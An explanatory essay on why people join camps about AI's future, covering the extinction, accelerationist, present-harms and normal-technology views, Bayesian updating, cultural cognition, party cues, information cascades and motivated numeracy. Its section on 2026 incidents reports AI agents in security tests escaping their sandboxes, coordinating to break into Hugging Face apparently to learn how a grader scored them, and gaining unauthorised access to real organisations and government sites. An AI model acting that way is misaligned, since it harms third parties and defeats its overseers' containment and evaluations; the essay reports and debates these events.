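# How people come to believe stories about the future of AI: group loyalty, predisposition and narrative

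## What do the camps in the AI debate disagree about?

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) and read much the same news about it hold very different beliefs about where it leads. Some expect human extinction, others expect an age of abundance, and many expect slow change like the spread of electricity. These beliefs tend to come in packages. A camp, often called a tribe in everyday writing, is a group of people who share such a package and whom they themselves or others see as a side. Camps also pass on risk stories, which are accounts of how AI leads to a good or bad outcome, with causes, actors and an ending.

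People often accept a camp's set of beliefs because of the company they keep, their temperament or the story they heard. These influences can have the most effect where evidence does not settle the question, and so far evidence has not settled much about the future of AI.

### The four camps

Those who fear extinction or loss of control argue that companies are building systems that may surpass people, that nobody has a reliable way to make such systems pursue what their makers intend (the problem of alignment), and that a failure could be permanent. *A guide to the AI tribes*, by Justen, traces this camp to a 1990s mailing list whose members wanted powerful AI as soon as possible. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later wanted AI development stopped. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, endorsed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction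 from AI should be a global priority". Members of the camp usually call their field AI safety, though others call them doomers. Justen works at a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, which has also put more than $530 million into reducing risks from advanced AI, so the guide was written from inside the dispute.

Accelerationists argue that if AI will cure diseases and speed up science, every year of delay means preventable deaths. They also distrust regulation, because it may give governments too much power and protect large companies against small ones and open-source developers. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022, and the investor Marc Andreessen popularised a milder version. Fewer people use the label now than in 2024, according to Justen, but the outlook persists among technology investors close to the Trump administration.

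Another group of critics puts present harms first. Their field grew up in the mid-2010s around research on bias, for example in facial recognition and in software that informs prison sentences. They have since added the treatment of data workers, energy and water use, copyright, and the concentration of wealth. According to *Humanity's Gambit*, a forum essay by a writer more sympathetic to the extinction camp, the book *The AI Con* argues that doomers and accelerationists both treat AI as godlike and draw attention away from problems that already exist. Two of these critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, coined the acronym TESCREAL for the philosophies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they believe underlie both camps. The label is hostile, but a 2024 column in Prospect reports that Andreessen has adopted it for himself.

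Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the view of AI as normal technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that a new method has to become a product, people and firms have to adopt the product, and organisations then have to change around it. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect large effects to take decades and think people can keep control of AI over that time, as they have of other tools. The view is a camp mainly in the sense that others treat it as a side. Justen does not count it as a tribe, because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it.

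### Four questions in one bundle

Each camp answers four questions at once, and a rough summary of the answers looks like this.

| Camp | How capable will AI become? | How dangerous is it? | Who gains or loses? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Beyond human level, perhaps soon | Possibly fatal to everyone | Everyone loses if control fails; until then companies gather power | Slow down or stop until safety methods catch up |
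| Accelerationists | Beyond human level, the sooner the better | Delay is the greater danger | Humanity gains from AI; large incumbents gain from regulation | Build fast and regulate little |
| Present harms first | Much less than its makers promise | Harmful already | Investors gain; workers, minorities and the climate lose | Regulate and repair the systems now in use |
| Normal technology | Steadily more capable, with slow effects | Serious but manageable | Depends on institutions; inequality is a likely cost | Build resilience and avoid drastic measures |

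A camp's answer to one question does not determine its answers to the others. Accelerationists and those who fear extinction often agree about capability and disagree only about danger. The normal-technology view may be closer to both on capability than its name suggests. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum interpreted it as allowing for gradual progress, over a few decades, to systems that could replace people in much of their work. AI also does not need to be very capable to be dangerous. For example, a biased program that decides who receives social benefits can do harm without any further progress in AI.

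People who agree that AI is dangerous can also disagree about what to do. Justen reports that within the extinction camp, people around Yudkowsky regard Anthropic as a hypocrite for building the technology it warns about, while people around Coefficient Giving see a cautious company that has to be at the frontier to do useful safety work. People who disagree about AI can also support the same policy. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, after a campaign that put the populist Steve Bannon and the progressive Elizabeth Warren on the same side. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against laws aimed at superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) does not extend to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

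Some combinations of views from opposing camps are inconsistent, but many are not. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, readings of evidence and predictions that reinforce one another. They warn that anyone who mixes their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence, may end up with an inconsistent hodgepodge. This warning seems too strong, because the same guide grants that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project on the *AI 2027* side, also treats their view as a set of separate claims, disputing six theses that include slow diffusion and the idea that people can control AI without solving alignment.

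Camps also explain each other's beliefs by pointing to motives. Andreessen's manifesto attributes caution about AI to a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and less energy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from someone who fears loss of control, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Accelerationists suspect that safety talk serves large companies that want rules to keep out competitors. Any of these explanations may be right about some people, but none is evidence about whether the belief is true.

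### Why the evidence fits several stories

The outcomes in dispute have no precedent, so no one can estimate their probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Forecasters instead extend current trends or reason by analogy, and both methods leave a lot out. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examined two scenarios in which humanity gradually loses power to AI, and objected that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Expectations can also change the outcome. Jedlička cites the old example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. A warning about AI might instead prompt precautions that prevent the predicted harm, which would make the warning look mistaken afterwards.

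Analogies also depend on the comparison class, the set of past cases a person uses to judge a new one. Someone who groups AI with electricity and the internet will naturally expect slow adoption, but the history of electricity offers little reassurance if AI is more like the arrival of a separate and more intelligent species. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats "is AI normal?" as the fundamental question of the dispute. Historical data alone cannot settle it, because the camps disagree about which history applies.

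Finally, evidence about whether a forecast was right comes late and is hard to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor think the term "artificial general intelligence" is so vague that people may not know whether it exists even after someone has built it. They and the *AI 2027* team disagree even about the present, including how quickly people are adopting AI. The forecasts that can already be checked have had mixed results. Each side can find encouragement in a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider it eerily accurate about the technology up to 2026 and mostly wrong about its social effects.

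### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 gave all the camps something new to interpret. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, which ran as agents, programs that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. They ran inside closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. According to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. Early coverage reported that the agents were stealing the answers to the test, but later accounts said they were trying to find out how an automated grader scored their work. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July,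 three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's. It identified three in which its Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*.

OpenAI paused training of its newest models twice. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and lasted two weeks. The company announced the second in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI itself links that pause to a different event, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according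 to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Readers of these reports drew different conclusions. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the AI safety community largely saw a crisis of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning, while cybersecurity practitioners largely saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. The Tribune's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is 'out of control', need stronger guardrails* reports that Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, blamed people who had rewarded the models for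 winning by any means. Some users of the social network Bluesky dismissed the attack as marketing. A columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic collected their replies in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* and thought they were looking for reasons to stop thinking about AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly changed their minds after the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. In their 2025 guide, they had written that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. They now write that they paid too little attention to risks before deployment and relied too much on companies to take basic precautions. They kept the rest of their framework, and see it as support for their view that the public learned about the agents while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm. This last point is weaker than the concession, because people who fear loss of control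 would also expect small incidents before large ones.

The camps' forecasts remain far apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Narayanan still expects AI to transform society over decades rather than months, as he told Persuasion. Positions on policy shifted somewhat, with Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all calling for slower development. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* notes that these calls met with scepticism about the three men's reasons. President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

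### How two careful readers can stay far apart

People can disagree this much without anyone ignoring the evidence, though some people surely do ignore it. The terms "predisposition" and "prior" help explain why. A predisposition is a value, trait or general outlook that a person had before seeing the evidence about AI, such as a distrust of large companies. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a new piece of evidence. A predisposition is not itself a probability, but it may raise or lower a prior.

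The likelihood ratio measures the strength of new evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's belief in the claim. In November 2026, computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator prompted speculation about superintelligence, although investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults. Large organisations have failures like these with or without superintelligence, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

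Bayes' rule combines the prior with the new evidence. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe by 2050, and Ben thinks the chance is 0.1%. Both then read a report that they agree is five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

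- Anna's prior odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplied by 5 they become 1.25, which is a probability of 1.25 / 2.25, or about 56%.
- Ben's prior odds are 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001. Multiplied by 5 they become about 0.005, which is a probability of about 0.5%.

Both updated correctly. Anna now thinks the catastrophe is more likely than not, and Ben still thinks it very unlikely. The gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 55, even though they read the same report and agreed on how strong its evidence was. Ben's probability has risen fivefold while Anna's has not quite tripled, though Ben may seem stubborn to an onlooker.

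Enough evidence can bring them to agree. Ben would need five independent reports of this strength to pass 50%. Ten articles about the Hugging Face attack would not count as ten independent reports, because they all cover the same event.

Real disputes are harder than the example because people also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who blames the attack on failing alignment will think it much more probable in a world heading for loss of control than in one that isn't. Someone who thinks any careless company would eventually have had such an accident will think it about equally probable in both, so they will barely change their estimate of the risk.

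Updating correctly doesn't make a prior sensible. Bayes' rule works the same way whether someone starts at 20% or 0.1%, and it doesn't determine which starting point is better. With no past cases to count, people have to get their prior from somewhere else, often from people they already trust.

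## Why do people take their views of a new technology from their group?

Few people can check a claim about a new technology. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system could escape its makers' control has to decide whom to believe, and most people start with those they already trust. Social scientists disagree about why: some hold that people believe claims of danger that fit their idea of a good society, while others focus on the social consequences of disagreeing with friends. Economists have shown that copying others can be a reasonable way to learn, though it sometimes leads a whole group to a false conclusion.

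### Dangers and the social order

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why people worry about some dangers and overlook others. They argued that people notice dangers when doing so supports the social order they prefer. A community that believes an activity harms everyone can restrict it and blame those who do it, so beliefs about danger strengthen some ways of living and weaken others.

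In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan divides the cultural theory of risk into two claims. The first is that particular fears suit particular ways of life. Rules gain force when people see rule-breakers as a threat to the innocent, and leaders lose authority when people see the leaders' habits as a threat. The second is that individuals drift towards the fears that suit the way of life they are committed to. On this account, people who argue about nuclear power are also arguing about how people should live together.

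Douglas placed ways of life on two axes, which she called group and grid. Group measures how much people depend on one another. People compete and fend for themselves where group is weak, but share many activities and value solidarity where it is strong. Grid measures how much rank and fixed roles limit what a person may do. Where grid is high, duties and privileges depend on things like sex, family, age or office, and where it is low, no role is closed to anyone on those grounds. An army regiment would be strong on group and high on grid, and a commune strong on group and low on grid.

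Douglas and Wildavsky's main example was environmental danger. Individualists tend to dismiss warnings about industry, because accepting them would justify restrictions on commerce. People who favour hierarchy dismiss them too, because the warnings imply that those in charge are incompetent. People who value both equality and solidarity readily believe the warnings, because they already see industry as a source of injustice and selfishness. But those who favour hierarchy may worry a great deal about social deviance, and individualists about anything that disrupts markets, so none of these groups is simply more fearful than the others.

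Douglas and Wildavsky explained beliefs by their usefulness to a way of life, but a belief can be useful to a group without anyone holding it for that reason. A full explanation also has to cover what happens in people's minds as they come to believe it.

### From theory to survey scales

Kahan's own version, cultural cognition, fills this gap with three ordinary psychological mechanisms. The first is trust. According to Kahan, Slovic and colleagues in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, people look for information about dangers from those who share their idea of a good life, and are more inclined to believe it when it comes from them. The second is selective attention and interpretation. People find it easier to believe that conduct they admire is good for society and conduct they despise is dangerous than the reverse. The third is identity-protective cognition, the proposed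 tendency to weigh evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a valued group. People are reluctant to disagree with their friends about a contested fact because they may lose emotional and practical support.

To test this, researchers have to measure a person's cultural worldview, meaning a preference about how society should be ordered. Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, made the first attempt in the early 1990s by surveying residents of San Francisco and Oakland. He built a separate scale for each worldview. Later researchers found that people's answers within a scale were often inconsistent, and that the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, a combination for which the theory has no clear prediction.

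Kahan and his colleagues use two scales instead. One runs from hierarchical to egalitarian and corresponds to grid, and the other from individualist to communitarian and corresponds to group. People say how far they agree with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" or "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country". Each person has a single position on each scale, so nobody can be a hierarchist and an egalitarian at once. Americans answer the statements fairly consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of that consistency which normally lies between 0 and 1, is above 0.70 for both scales.

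### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan's team wanted to see opinions form, so they needed a technology that most people knew nothing about. They chose nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. In polls, the few people who had heard a lot about it were the most favourable, and some commentators inferred that the rest of the public would come to like it as they learned more. The team tested this idea in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Nature Nanotechnology, 2009). The detailed figures are in a working paper by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008).

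In December 2006, about 1,850 Americans from an online panel took part, with the results weighted to represent the country. Roughly 1,500 read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, in random order. One listed possible benefits, such as stronger materials, better treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other explained that research on the risks was inconclusive, but that some of the materials might harm people who inhaled them or damage the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security.

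Everyone then rated the technology on a four-point scale, from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks). The average ratings were as follows.

| Worldview | Definition only | Definition plus risks and benefits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
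| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Across the whole sample, reading the information made no difference to how favourable people were towards nanotechnology. But hierarchical individualists who read it were more favourable than those who did not, while communitarians of both kinds who read it were less favourable. Hierarchical individualists were 0.08 points less favourable than egalitarian communitarians among people who had not read the information, and 0.24 points more favourable among those who had.

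The two columns come from different people, so the table doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The researchers used different groups because people who answer the same question before and after reading something may shift their answer just to seem open-minded.

The experiment also cast doubt on the idea that knowing about a technology makes people favour it. Among those who read only the definition, 81% of people who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. Kahan said in the press release, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), that people who are enthusiastic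 about technology tend to learn about new technologies before others do.

The result is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame implies. If the informed group divided evenly, each of the four types had fewer than 90 people. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Even so, the split between hierarchists and egalitarians was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Pew Charitable Trusts also reported that egalitarians and communitarians tend to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but in the working paper's averages, only hierarchical communitarians fell below 2.5, the middle of the scale. The other types that became less favourable still leaned slightly towards the benefits.

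The participants also read the paragraphs alone, and nobody told them what people like them thought. The experiment therefore supports the claim that values shape how people interpret information. It is weaker evidence that the participants were protecting their place in a group, because groups hardly had positions on a subject as obscure as nanotechnology.

### Objections to the worldview scales

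Critics have objected that worldviews explain little of what people think. The companion paper by Kahan and colleagues partly supports this objection. Among people who had read only the definition of nanotechnology, hierarchists and egalitarians gave almost the same average answer, as did individualists and communitarians. In a statistical model that included many other traits, each worldview scale accounted for well under 1% of the variation in opinion. All the traits together explained 18%, rising to 29% when the researchers added how good or bad nanotechnology made people feel. The researchers had expected hierarchical people to feel more positive about it, but found the opposite.

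Kahan's side can answer that the model includes political ideology and concern about other environmental risks, which overlap with worldviews and would absorb some of their effect. They can also say that people need some information before they can judge a technology by their values, and that the informed group did divide. This second reply is fair for nanotechnology, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because whenever worldviews fail to predict opinion, people may not have learned enough yet. Even in the informed group the effect was small. The gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians moved by 0.32 points on a scale three points wide.

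Another complaint is that the scales leave out fatalism. Many cultural theorists call people who combine weak group with high grid fatalists, meaning that they think they have little power over their lives and that precautions are futile. Kahan instead puts hierarchical individualists in that corner, such as the cowboy in the Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference but runs his ranch by strict rank. Kahan replies that he has never understood how fatalism could be a way of life that a group shares, and thinks it may be a personality trait. He adds that Dake's first studies and Wildavsky's later writing also left it out. These reasons may justify leaving out fatalism in studies of guns or pollution. The omission could matter more for AI, because someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that nobody can stop it has no obvious place on the two scales.

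The wording is also very American. Douglas herself made this criticism, and Kahan concedes that a straight translation would probably fail in Sweden or Brazil. He argues that people with the same worldview can hold different opinions in different places, so researchers should write new statements for each country. This is sensible, but it makes countries difficult to compare, and it lets researchers keep adjusting the statements until they predict the opinions they are meant to explain.

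Some survey statements come close to measuring opinions about technology directly. Dake's egalitarian scale included the view that big institutions and "technological growth" get in the way of sharing and brotherhood. Someone who agrees with that will probably worry about new technologies too, but the connection does little to explain why. Kahan's statements mostly avoid technology, although they include the view that government regulations are a waste of time and money. People who agree are likely to oppose regulating AI whatever they believe about its risks.

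Scholars also disagree about whether worldviews belong to individuals or institutions. The cultural theorist Steve Rayner argued that they belong to institutions, so a person takes on one outlook at work and another at home. Kahan doubts this, but accepts that it could be tested by moving people at random between settings and seeing whether their fears changed. When he wrote, he knew of nobody who had run such a test.

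### Party over policy

The nanotechnology experiment did not mention what other people thought. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen had earlier kept a policy the same and changed only who supported it. His *Party Over Policy* (2003) reports four studies of American students and welfare policy. They did not involve a new technology, but they show the effect of an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that followers use to identify their side's position.

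In the first study, 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare read what they thought was a newspaper report about a proposed state programme. Some read about a generous version, which gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and up to eight years of support. Others read about a harsh version, which gave $250 a month and partial insurance, with a lifetime limit of 18 months. Cohen had made both more extreme than any real programme. The report also said that either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

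The students followed their party. On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals gave the plan an average of 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. Whether the plan was generous or harsh made no difference to how either group rated it overall. Most of the students had noticed the details and could recall them accurately afterwards.

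The details did matter when there was no party label. In a second study, of liberals only, students who didn't know the parties' positions preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. When Cohen told others that Democrats backed the harsh plan and Republicans the generous one, the preference reversed, to 5.00 for the harsh plan and 3.20 for the generous. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare were swayed as much as the rest. A third study found the same reversal among conservatives who saw both plans side by side. They reported reading equally carefully whether or not they knew the parties' positions.

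The students also did not notice their party's influence on them. Asked what had shaped their opinion, those in the first study rated the details of the proposal 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican only 3.25. They did think that party influenced other people, especially their political opponents. The fourth study suggested how people can miss this influence on themselves. The party's position changed what students assumed the policy would do and which moral values they thought were at stake, so they could feel they were judging the policy on its merits.

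These were small studies of unusually partisan students. The reports in the first study also quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan, so the students may have been responding to arguments as well as labels. Cohen checked this with 29 more liberals, who saw the generous plan either with no comment or with only the percentages showing that Democrats opposed it. Support was 5.20 without the percentages and 4.07 with them. The difference was smaller than in the main studies, but it suggests that the label has an effect of its own.

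Party loyalty also appears to shape views outside the laboratory. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, studied two real welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms started by the parties they supported. The effect probably has limits. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a recent study in which people with clear information about a policy relied less on party cues, though encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. Cohen's students had plenty of detail and still followed their party, so the two results are not easy to reconcile. Cohen expected groups to have most influence where the facts and the moral stakes are ambiguous, as they are in most questions about the future of AI.

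### What a wrong belief costs

People may let their friends or their party decide what they believe about a danger, even one that could affect them, because disagreeing with the group could hurt them more than being wrong.

Suppose a wrong national policy on AI would cost a citizen $50,000, and her vote has one chance in 10 million of deciding the policy. If she is wrong about AI and votes accordingly, the expected cost to her is $50,000 divided by 10 million, or half a cent. But if all her friends work at AI companies, or all of them campaign against those companies, she could lose invitations, help and perhaps a job by telling them they are mistaken. For purely selfish purposes, she is therefore better off agreeing with her friends than being right about AI.

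In *Socially adaptive belief*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2021) argues that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to reward them for it. Other people often reward beliefs that have little support and punish reasonable ones, so adapting to them can lead a person away from the truth. Williams thinks this helps explain habits such as rationalisation, flattering illusions about oneself and identity-protective cognition. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, he also discusses how beliefs can signal loyalty. An odd belief may do this better than an obvious one, because outsiders would not hold it.

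The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on theory and on how well it connects other findings. It also assumes that people care mainly about themselves. If the wrong policy would cost 300 million people $50,000 each, the total expected cost of the citizen's mistaken vote is $1.5 million, so someone who cares about strangers has a good reason to get the answer right. Some people also bear the consequences of their own mistakes about AI. A hospital manager who buys a useless diagnostic system will face complaints, and an investor who bets on a boom that never comes will lose money. If the argument is correct, people like them should rely less on their group for their beliefs about AI, at least for the beliefs they act on.

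### When following the group makes sense

People who adopt their group's view may be using the best information they have, rather than avoiding trouble. Suppose three friends each get a question right two times in three, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right 20 times in 27, or about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for each friend alone. Shared values can also be a reason for trust, because someone who cares about the same things as the listener is likely to mention the risks and benefits that matter to the listener. Cohen's students could argue that if 95% of the politicians who share their values support a plan, those politicians may have noticed something good about it that a short newspaper report left out. This defence is weaker because the students did not know they were relying on their group's view.

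Even sensible copying can go wrong when people can see what others decided but not why. Economists call the result an information cascade. In a simple example, people in a long line say one after another whether AI will destroy more jobs in their town than it creates. Yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each person has privately read something that points to the right answer two times in three, and hears all the earlier answers. Everyone wants to be right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with what they have read themselves.

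- The first person answers according to what she has read. Suppose she says yes.
- The second person also says yes if his reading points that way. If it points to no, the evidence is balanced, so he goes with his own reading and says no. Either way, his answer reveals what he read.
- If both said yes, the third person says yes whatever she has read, because two readings in favour outweigh one against.
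- Her answer therefore tells the fourth person nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also says yes, and so does everyone after him.

If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel out and the third and fourth start over. Both people in a pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and otherwise they disagree. The cascade starts with the first pair that agrees. The chance that this pair is wrong, and that everyone after them is wrong too, is therefore 1/9 divided by 5/9 (the chance that a pair agrees), or one in five.

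Each person in the line is acting reasonably, because someone who ignored the others would be wrong one time in three, and joining the cascade improves on that. But the group wastes nearly everything its members know, because the hundredth "yes" adds no information to the first two. If 101 people instead wrote down what they had read and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

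Cascades can also produce opposing camps even when the groups have the same values. If two groups go through this process on the same question, each hearing only its own members, they will reach opposite answers 32% of the time (2 × 4/5 × 1/5). Members of each group would then see a large, unanimous and apparently well-informed community on their own side.

Beliefs that spread in this way should be easy to change, unlike beliefs that people hold to keep their friends. The cascade rests on a lead of two readings, which together make the popular answer four times as likely to be right as wrong. Someone whose source is right nine times in ten has stronger evidence. If she disagrees and the others know how good her source is, the next person should follow her even if his own reading favoured the popular answer. People could prevent the cascade altogether by saying what they had read as well as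 what they had concluded.

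## Does group loyalty distort reasoning, or do people start from different beliefs?

Dan Kahan and his colleagues have argued that on questions that divide groups, people with strong reasoning skills use them to defend their side, even though the same skills could help them check the numbers and notice their side's mistakes. They think these people therefore end up further apart than everyone else. If they are right, expertise is little protection against believing a story about AI out of loyalty to friends.

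Most later experiments did not find this effect. Some found that people read evidence in their own side's favour, but loyalty need not be the cause, because members of different groups also start with different beliefs and trust different sources.

### One table, two topics

The idea that group loyalty distorts reasoning came partly from surveys. According to *Pro‐Science Beliefs* (2025), the more reflective liberals are, the more they tend to see climate change as risky, while the most reflective conservatives are the least likely to accept the scientific consensus. Researchers have found similar gaps on stem cell research, evolution and the big bang. Surveys cannot show why these gaps exist, so Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested the idea with an experiment in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017).

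In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. Some participants then read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. They saw the counts below, without the last column, and had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
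|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The people who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them recovered (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who did not use it (107 of 128). The cream looks effective at first because about three times as many users got better as got worse, and about twice as many people got better with the cream as without it. The first comparison leaves out the people who recovered without the cream, and the second ignores the difference in group sizes.

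Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as the results of a gun law. The rows were now cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns were cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. For each topic, the researchers also made a version with the column headings swapped. The right answer in one gun-law version was that the ban reduced crime, and in the other that it increased crime. A quick look at the table suggested the wrong answer in both. Each person saw only one of the four versions.

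Overall, 59% of people got the answer wrong. Numeracy helped a great deal on the skin cream problem, and liberals and conservatives did about equally well. Of those who had scored seven or more on the numeracy test, 75% answered it correctly. On the gun ban problem, only 57% of these high scorers were right, and their accuracy depended on whether the right answer suited their politics. In the researchers' statistical model, people who scored seven were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data went against it. Among people who scored three, the gap was 25 points.

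Kahan and colleagues explain this by saying that people accept the first answer that comes to mind if they like it and look again if they do not. A numerate person who looks again can find the mistake. The model's estimates fit this explanation. When the right answer suited their side, highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate ones, and highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely. When it did not suit them, the advantage was only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals. The researchers also point out that participants cannot simply have been repeating their party's position, because then the less numerate would have done just as well as the numerate whenever that position was correct.

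The result became famous, but the evidence for its most surprising part was weak. The 20-point gap between 25 and 45 points had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4. About one participant in ten scored seven or more on the test, so if the four versions went to equal numbers of people, only around 55 of these high scorers saw a gun-ban table.

Unexpectedly, the average participant was also 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it reduced it. The researchers suspected that many people in both parties already expected gun bans to fail. If so, the difference came from prior beliefs, which the researchers had not measured, and not from group loyalty.

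### Larger studies

Other teams tried to repeat the finding, which psychologists call motivated numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported not finding it in a study mainly about a way to reduce bias. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, replied on its blog (2017) that readers should first ask whether the study was a convincing replication. The original researchers also argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers do not represent typical Americans and could miss the effect.

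*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists six failed replications, three with mixed results and one independent success, in Australia. One of the mixed results is from a 2021 replication by Persson and colleagues, who published their plan in advance and tested about 3,000 people. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) instead describes that study as failing to find any general link between numeracy and political bias.

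Stagnaro and his co-authors designed their own study to meet the objection about samples. They used a panel that represents the American population, and one of the original researchers agreed in advance that it was representative enough. The 2,355 participants took the numeracy test in January 2022 and read a table with the original numbers. They were randomly assigned a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

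People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy did not widen this gap, because more numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was actually larger among people with below-average numeracy, at 19 points compared with 2 points for the rest, although this difference was not statistically significant. Only the tax question showed a pattern like the original one, and that was not significant either.

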